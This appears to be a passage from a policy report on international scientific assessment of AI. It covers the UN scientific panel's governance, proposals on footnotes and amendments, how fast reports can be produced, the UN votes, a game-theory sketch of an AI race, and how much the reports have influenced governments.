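Morse and colleagues looked for a middle way. Under their proposal, an annual report would go through four steps:

1. A committee of 15 to 20 experts, with no direct ties to industry or government, would write it.
2. A council of 40 countries, elected by the General Assembly for three years, would review it.
3. Any country on the council could add a footnote saying that it disagreed. The council could also change the wording if two-thirds of its members voted for the change.
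4. The council would approve the report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority.

On a council of 40, a two-thirds majority is 27 votes. A single country could not hold up the report, as it can when everyone has to agree, but 14 countries could block its approval.

Morse and colleagues compare the footnotes to the reservations that countries attach to treaties, which let them join without accepting every paragraph. If the only country to add a footnote disputing a finding about a company's models was that company's home country, readers might suspect it of protecting the company. Advisory councils of companies and civil society groups could also add footnotes if all the council's members agreed.

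The governments' power to amend is harder to defend. In the Oxford proposal, 27 governments could overrule the experts, who would not have the veto that IPCC scientists have. If most governments on the council wanted cheap access to open models, they could weaken a warning about those models over every expert's objection. The experts might also soften their draft in advance to avoid a vote.

Morse and colleagues accept some political influence because they think governments will then find the work more relevant and do more to publicise it. They also want the leading AI countries on the council, since leaving them out would damage the panel's credibility. But their voting rule could fail to win those countries over. The United States and China could both oppose an amendment and lose by 38 votes to 2. The report would then have the council's approval, but the two governments that matter most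 for controlling frontier AI would have recorded their disagreement in footnotes.

A better compromise would still let governments add footnotes but no longer let them amend the text. Governments would comment on a draft, and the experts would correct any mistakes. A country that still disagreed with a finding could say so in a footnote, and the experts could add a short reply. Countries would feel less ownership of the report than if they could rewrite it, but readers would know which words came from scientists and which from governments.

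### How fast can experts check their work?

Line-by-line approval and scientific review both take time. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an assessment cycle lasts six to seven years at the IPCC and three years at IPBES. The Council calls these cycles "infamously long" but notes that they leave time for extensive review of drafts.

United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* argues that fields like AI need reports faster than traditional panels have learned to produce them. Even an annual report may be too slow for some subjects. In July 2026, the UN panel cited a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of software tasks that AI can complete. At that rate, the length would grow roughly three- to eightfold between annual reports.

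| Publication | How often | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC assessment | Every six to seven years | Extensive outside review, and governments approve the summary | Much of the evidence on AI would be out of date |
| IPBES assessment | About every three years | Time for extensive review | Still slow for AI |
| UN panel's annual report | Every year | Ready for each Global Dialogue | Little time to check a very broad report |
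| Working-group reports in the Oxford proposal | Every six months, with extra reports on urgent subjects | Close attention to one subject | Constant work for experts who also have other jobs |
| UN panel's thematic briefs | When needed | Can respond to an incident within weeks | Less scientific scrutiny |

The UN panel's preliminary report shows how haste can lead to errors. Its members, appointed in February 2026, had to publish in July, and Ressa said they had roughly a month to argue about the contents. The executive summary misstated the panel's own figure on new kinds of work, and the report contradicted itself about deepfakes and elections. A reviewer with a few extra weeks could have caught both problems.

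The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says it is preparing its first full annual report, which will inform the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. Bengio told the General Assembly that the panel might also set up a way to consult experts and other interested people outside it. If it does, they should see a draft of the report early enough for their comments to influence it.

Writing reports faster does not make good evidence available sooner. As Bengio explained, researchers need months or years to study AI's effects and publish their results, and companies release new models in the meantime. An expert who writes a brief within a month of an incident therefore has to rely more on company statements and research that has not been peer reviewed. Such a brief could still be useful. According to Bommasani, the Safety Report does not require its sources to be peer reviewed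 either, and its writers judge a source by its originality, its impact and how openly it describes its methods and limitations.

A panel should publish different findings at different speeds. A test score can be out of date in three months, so a short update is good enough. The effect of AI on wages takes years to measure, and a government loses little by waiting for a properly reviewed chapter. The panel should state in each update who has checked it, and list in the next annual report which of the update's conclusions still hold. Otherwise, officials may keep quoting a hurried update long after better evidence has appeared.

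### Could a conference find the consensus?

In 2025, Bommasani proposed that NeurIPS, a research conference, was best placed to help experts reach agreement. Bommasani distinguished between producing evidence, which researchers already did, reviewing it, which the Safety Report did, and forming a consensus about it. A review can identify what experts already agree on, but Bommasani thought someone also had to help them reach agreement. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, and it has a strong reputation among scientists.

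Bommasani suggested three cheap experiments:

- **A standing working group** would lead discussions throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference.
- **A special track for papers** would encourage surveys of what researchers believe and analyses of why studies conflict.
- **Public debates** would address questions on which researchers disagree, with surveys before and after to measure their views.

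NeurIPS could then decide whether to continue. The surveys are perhaps the most useful idea, because they would show whether hearing the best arguments brings AI researchers closer to agreement. Hearing the arguments mostly failed to do this in the 2023 forecasting project.

One objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani notes that some experts expect AI to replace human labour entirely by 2027, while others think it will be an important but normal technology. But climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached consensus only through sustained effort, so Bommasani argues that AI researchers should at least try. AI researchers can also look for less obvious common ground. For example, people who disagree about whether to worry more about present or future risks can still agree that everyone needs better measurements. Researchers can also agree on what they do not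 know and how to find out. The Safety Report, for example, found broad agreement that experts should judge open models by their marginal risk, even though they disagree about how large that risk is.

The comparison with climate science is only moderately encouraging. The IPCC took 31 years from its first report, in 1990, to call human influence on the climate unequivocal, and its subject changed more slowly than AI does. Bommasani's other two replies are convincing, but they make the goal more modest. Researchers can agree on how to measure a risk without agreeing on its size. Agreement on measurement would still help a legislator who has to specify which tests a company must run, and Bommasani never claimed that researchers could agree on everything.

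Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding and that many attendees come from industry, but thinks it could manage conflicts of interest as it does when reviewing papers. That approach wouldn't fully carry over to a debate, because the organisers can't replace half the audience the way an editor can replace one reviewer who has a conflict. They could instead publish survey results separately for people who work for AI companies and people who don't.

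Bommasani also warned that several groups seeking consensus at once could fragment the field. The proposal predates the UN panel, so NeurIPS would now add to the problem. NeurIPS could avoid this by taking on narrow technical questions, such as which tests to trust, and passing its results to the panel and the Safety Report. AI researchers are much less qualified to find a consensus on wages or elections.

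### One claim, written three ways

The effect of AI on early-career jobs is a good test of these methods, because the evidence is real but incomplete. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI contrasts the relative fall in employment among young Americans in exposed occupations with Danish data that show almost no effect. It also warns that some companies may exaggerate the role of AI when they announce layoffs. A panel that wanted a sentence all its members could accept might write:

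> AI is changing the labour market. Its effects are uncertain and differ between countries, and early-career workers may be exposed.

An employment minister would learn that the experts consider young workers worth watching, but not whether anything had happened to them yet, or where. Ministers could quote "may be exposed" to argue for paying for a training scheme, or "uncertain" to argue against it. The panel was not much more specific in its own list of evidence gaps, where it said that research did not allow a clear conclusion and that early-career workers were "potentially exposed".

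If the panel used the IPCC's vocabulary, it could separate the fall in employment from its cause. The panel did not grade these findings, so the grades here are only illustrative:

> In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers (medium confidence). AI is the main cause of this fall (limited evidence, low agreement). In Denmark, AI has had almost no effect on hours, wages or hiring overall (medium confidence). There is too little evidence to say whether either result applies to most developing countries.

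This is much more useful. The minister now knows that young Americans have probably lost ground, that experts disagree about whether AI is to blame, and that nobody should assume the same is happening in Kenya. But the minister still does not know why the experts disagree, so cannot tell which policy might help.

A side-by-side version would explain the disagreement:

Young Americans in occupations exposed to AI have lost ground, while Danish data show almost no overall effect. Some experts think AI is replacing the tasks that beginners do, and that national averages hide the harm to them. If they are right, young Danes in the same occupations should be losing ground too. Others think Danish institutions protect workers, in which case young Danes should be doing better than young Americans. Or American employers may be hiring fewer beginners for other reasons and blaming AI, in which case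 companies that hardly use AI should have cut back just as much.

The minister can now connect each explanation to a policy and knows what evidence to ask for. If AI is replacing beginners' tasks, the government could subsidise first jobs or change what colleges teach. If Danish institutions make the difference, officials should find out which ones and whether they would work elsewhere. If employers are only blaming AI, the usual remedies for a weak job market make more sense.

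However, this version doesn't show which explanation has the most support, so a minister could choose the one that suited a policy already in the budget. The panel could prevent this by grading each explanation as well as describing it. That would take at least half a page per claim, so a panel that covers everything from farming to deepfakes could not do it for every sentence, but it could for the ten or twenty claims that governments argue about most.

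Under all three explanations, the minister would need better figures. The panel says the economic effects of AI will remain hard to measure unless countries update their official statistics and AI developers share more data. A government could start by counting how many beginners employers hire in each occupation and recording whether those employers use AI.

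## Would governments and companies act on its findings?

A minister who understands why young people are losing jobs still has to pay for a remedy, and a company that accepts a warning about its model may have to give up sales to act on it. In Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Maria Ressa, the UN panel's co-chair, says no country can deal with AI alone and that the UN could organise a joint response, but she asks whether its member states will act.

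Shared evidence could help most in countries that cannot test AI themselves. The governments and companies that control AI already know a good deal about it, and their reasons for not acting have more to do with competition and power than with a lack of knowledge.

### From no vote to 117 to 2

When the General Assembly created the UN panel in August 2025, no country asked for a vote. The United States was willing to vote alone at that meeting. It demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost 114 to 1, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

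Less than six months later, the United States did demand a vote on appointing the panel's 40 members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

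The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes two further objections from the United States, which would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence and considered the selection of members "non-transparent".

The panel had no members in August, but by February it had 40 named members, including two from China and one from Russia. This could explain the complaint about selection, but not the complaint about the UN's mandate, which applied equally in August. A more general change in US policy probably mattered too, since in January Trump had ordered the United States to leave the IPCC and dozens of other organisations. A change of government does not explain the different response, because Trump was president on both dates, and the panel's findings do not explain it either,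 because its members had not started work.

Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian member's links with Russian institutions, but it supported the panel itself and joined an EU statement welcoming it. Tunisia also abstained, and 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote.

In November 2026 governments voted again, on a Russian draft about the UN's role in AI. RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) describes it as a resolution to support the work of the panel and the Dialogue. This time the majority was much smaller:

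| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Create the panel and the Dialogue | No vote | – | – |
| February 2026 | Appoint the panel's members | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2026 | Approve the Russian draft in committee | 79 | 57 | 47 |

The fall from 117 to 79 does not mean that 38 governments lost confidence in the panel's science. The EU, which has backed the panel from the start, opposed the draft because it thought Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed it. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly procedural, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies. Russia's deputy ambassador said that the draft was meant to be non-political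 and that Russia would promote it before the full Assembly considered it in December, according to Sputnik's *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026).

Although none of these arguments was about the panel's accuracy, they could still damage the panel if governments come to associate it with whichever country last sponsored a resolution about it.

### What the United States does instead

The United States has also withdrawn its support from the Safety Report. The 2025 edition carried the name of the US Department of Commerce. Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to sign the final version, which was published with the backing of the United Kingdom, China and the EU. It is unclear whether the officials objected to the content or wanted fewer international commitments.

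The American government has arranged its own access to evidence. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing. Separately, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, has made testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

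An official who can examine an unreleased model for a month may know more about it than anyone on the UN panel. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not say the government will use those 30 days for testing, so it may learn less than it could. But the government could fix that without the UN's help.

The United States accepts some intervention in AI and some international cooperation on it. Its government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and at a summit in June, 34 other countries signed its joint statement in favour of AI-led growth. But it wants to choose its partners and keep the final decision, and a more rigorous scientific report would not change that.

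### What China and developing countries want

China voted for the panel and supported the 2026 Safety Report. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, China's representative asked it to make capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI themselves) a "core issue".

China gives up little by supporting the panel, because the panel cannot restrict Chinese companies and some of its findings are flattering. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), notes that the panel described Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek as important to the supply of open models. The commentary also argues that a shared assessment would help countries with little computing power or expertise join the discussion. Unlike the American government, it supports more global institutions for AI, including independent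 testing and common channels for reporting incidents.

China is also building its own institution. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably be based in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a private discussion noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, and thought the organisation was more about appearances than commitments. China could still turn to it if the UN panel becomes inconvenient.

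The Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, had wanted governments to have more say over the panel. When the Assembly created the panel, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the bloc, said its members had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up their priorities. According to the United Nations transcript of the June 2026 briefing, Ressa said the panel's independence had been so contentious because developing countries know what it means to depend on systems they did not build and cannot inspect.

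Those countries can see government influence as protection from foreign companies. At the same briefing, Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, insisted on each state's sovereign right to set its own AI policy and on a crucial role for governments in any future arrangements. The United States has a similar concern about sovereignty, but that concern led it to vote the other way.

The Group of 77 also asked the panel how countries could finance AI, obtain technology from abroad and overcome intellectual property barriers. The panel can report what has worked elsewhere, but it can't make rich countries pay or companies share their technology, so even a perfect answer would leave the bloc without most of what it wants.

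### When both sides believe the warning

Even governments that agree about a danger may not act on it. Suppose two rival countries have read the same assessment and accept all of it. Each must decide whether to rush out a powerful AI model or wait for more testing. Rushing gives a country an advantage worth 6 units, but creates a danger with an expected cost of 4 units to each country. Their results would be:

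| | Country B waits | Country B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A waits** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −4, B: 2 |
| **Country A rushes** | A: 2, B: −4 | A: −2, B: −2 |

If B waits, A gains 2 by rushing. If B rushes, A loses 2 by rushing and 4 by waiting. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both rush and each lose 2, although both would have been better off waiting.

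Better evidence would stop the race by itself only if it raised the countries' estimate of the cost far enough. Let *h* be the expected cost to each country when one of them rushes. A country that rushes changes its own result by 6 − *h*, so neither has a reason to rush if *h* is above 6. If both rush, each ends up with 6 − 2*h*, which is negative once *h* is above 3. If *h* is between 3 and 6, both would benefit from a deal to wait, but each would be tempted to break it. A report that raised their estimate of *h* from 4 to 7 would stop the race by itself, while one that raised it from 4 to 5 would make the race look worse without stopping it.

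The numbers are invented, and real governments deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them more chances to build trust. Two competing companies could face the same problem. In the middle range, each side needs a way to check that the other is waiting. A review body could not negotiate the deal, but it could help by assessing which methods of checking work.

The participants Tanner and colleagues describe doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. They suggested responses to incidents involving open-weight models as one example. This is a sensible place to start because neither government benefits when criminals misuse a model that anyone can download.

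### The case against an IPCC for AI

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that governments would be wrong to rely on such a body. Besides its complaints about conformity and politically chosen authors, it repeats the criticism that the IPCC emphasises risks and plays down uncertainty and good news. If an AI panel did the same, governments that trusted it might restrict useful technology without good reason.

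In an article for Fox News, Jessica Melugin, who directs CEI's technology centre, argues that the IPCC politicises its science by letting governments help write its reports, and that extreme scenarios have distorted policymakers' view of climate change. CEI's *Why creating an international body for AI is a bad idea* describes the alternative as trusting market forces to handle AI better than "state planners". In CEI's *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, Melugin adds that global regulation rarely achieves its goals and underestimates people's ability to adapt, and cites the IPCC as an example of failure.

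The IPCC is a poor example because it does not regulate anything. Its record also gives only limited support to the charge of alarmism. Its past temperature projections were broadly right, and the researchers who studied its language found it too cautious. The complaint about scenarios is fairer, since many studies of climate damage assumed very high emissions that many researchers now consider unlikely. An AI panel could make a similar mistake by describing the worst case in detail without saying how likely it is.

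Melugin's objection to government editing does not apply to either AI body, because governments can't change their findings. But excluding governments from the editing can reduce the findings' political legitimacy. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) recommended deep involvement by member states in a UN report because it would give the conclusions that legitimacy. It thought no single body could be rigorous, fast and widely accepted at once, so it wanted several with different strengths.

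The Institute took a testing agreement that Rishi Sunak had negotiated with eight companies at Bletchley as a sign that a panel could lead to government approval of models before release. But governments can arrange early access to models without a scientific panel, as the American government has done while opposing the UN's panel.

The best reply to the Institute is that lawmakers will make decisions about AI anyway. Without a public review, they will have to rely more on companies, campaigners and their own officials, all of whom can exaggerate or leave things out. A legislator who opposes regulation can also use a good review, for example by quoting the UN panel's admission that it could not say which governance measures work.

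This reply depends on the panel keeping to its role. When the UN panel wrote that legal incentives "are needed", it gave the Institute's supporters a reason to think they were right. Some of them would oppose an international panel even if it always kept to its role, because they think markets should have more power and governments less. Evidence about AI can inform that view but is unlikely to reverse it.

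### What happened in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the UN panel published its report. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The panel presented its findings, and delegates discussed them under four headings: opportunities, the gap between countries, safety and human rights.

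The two diplomats who chaired the meeting then summarised where views seemed to be converging. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas:

1. AI holds great promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build the capacity to use it.
2. Countries have very unequal access to infrastructure, computing power, data and skills, so they need investment and cooperation.
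3. Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
4. Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring people together.

These points overlap with the panel's report, but most governments could have accepted them without reading it. The points omit the panel's main warning, that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, and include no commitment requiring a government to act by a particular date.

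The more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers received beforehand help to explain the emphasis. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who stressed adoption and economic growth. The EU asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

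Participants in the later private discussion were fairly positive. Some thought the panel had given the UN a reason to talk about safety and security as well as capacity, and several saw the meeting as the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. Others found it abstract. At a side event that the Global Network Initiative reported on, participants complained that such forums rarely explain how people's contributions affect the outcome. The panel's influence would be easier to judge if the chairs had said which of its findings changed anyone's position.

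### The Secretary-General's lesson

Guterres made much more use of the findings than the delegates did. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he drew "a single lesson" from the report, that the longer AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and people will have. He therefore told governments not to wait, saying, "The science is here. We can no longer say we did not know."

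In Geneva, Guterres set out four priorities, which IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. He also called for data centres to run entirely on renewable energy by 2030 and for controls on autonomous weapons. The panel had not established the case for either. It had listed AI's environmental effects among its evidence gaps, and military AI is outside its mandate.

A political leader is entitled to go beyond the evidence and argue for a policy. In June, the EU had asked how the panel would tell governments that its findings supported a particular response without overstepping its mandate, and one answer is to leave that to a political leader. But when the same person launches a scientific report and announces what it means for policy, listeners may attribute both to the scientists. The Fudan commentary drew a noticeably different lesson from the same report, that governments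 should avoid acting hastily as well as waiting too long.

### Citation and influence

A report influences a government only if the government would have decided differently without it. This is hard to establish even when the government cites the report, because legislators often look for evidence after they have made up their minds.

California's SB 53 is one of the better examples of a government acting on expert findings. Participants in the July discussion said that its incident-reporting rules cover four categories of risk and draw on the Safety Report and the state's own report on frontier AI. The timing is consistent with this. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and called for empirical evidence, experts wrote the state report, and Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. But SB 53 was milder than the vetoed bill, so he might have signed it without either report. If experts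 did influence him, those he had asked for advice probably mattered more than the international ones.

The Safety Report may have had a different influence in China. According to the same participants, its division of risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appears in Chinese AI law and shapes how officials track those risks. Categories can matter because an official who has a heading for malfunctions will start collecting examples of them. But the participants were anonymous, and they disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously without evidence of artificial general intelligence.

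An article in China Daily, a state newspaper, highlighted the attention that the 2026 Safety Report gave to China's own AI safety framework and to voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. China was already doing these things, so the citation isn't evidence that the report changed what China does.

The Safety Report's influence on companies is harder to assess. The 2026 edition counted 12 companies that published or updated policies in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. They did so after the first edition appeared, but Anthropic had published such a policy in September 2023, before work on the report began, so the experts were at least partly describing what companies already did. A clearer sign of influence would be a company that tightened a test or delayed a release and cited one of the experts' findings as the reason.

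The two bodies may have had more effect on what people discuss. Participants in the July discussion thought international forums were converging on a common list of risks, including job losses, biological weapons and harm from deepfakes, partly because both reports, which Bengio helped lead, covered them. It is too early to expect laws based on the UN panel's work, because most legislatures take more than five months to pass one.

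### Who is short of evidence?

Lack of evidence hinders governments that cannot test AI models. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* quotes Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research organisation in Goa, as saying that "the lack of oversight capacity" is one of the least discussed AI divides. Developing countries need help to evaluate models, set standards for buying them and report incidents.

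Organizations that buy AI systems have an incentive to act on the UN panel's findings, because they don't want to pay for a faulty product. A health ministry buying a chatbot for rural clinics, for example, might have only the seller's English test results and nobody who can check them. The panel's findings about poor performance in underrepresented languages would give officials a reason to demand tests in the languages their patients speak. A hospital or bank in a rich country could use the findings in the same way.

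Legislators with few technical staff are in a similar position, at least on narrow questions such as which incidents companies should report. New York and California have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, and a shared assessment could help other places do the same.

The EU already has a detailed AI law and its own scientific advisers. It values the panel's evidence, but other pressures determine how quickly it acts. In the summer of 2026 it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, a delay the European Commission had proposed before the panel had any members.

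A lack of evidence is even less of an obstacle for the United States, China and the leading developers. The developers know more about their unreleased models than any outside expert, and their executives can speak to governments directly. At the G7 summit in June, leaders invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch to discuss regulation. If a developer keeps selling a model despite a known fault, another description of the fault may not persuade it to stop. Customers, courts or regulators who read the same description might persuade it, because they can make the fault expensive.

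Even where a lack of evidence is the main obstacle, a free report is not always enough. Zambia abstained in November because developing countries had no secured funding to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Zambian officials can download the panel's findings, but they also need staff to apply them at home and money to attend the meeting where other governments will discuss them.
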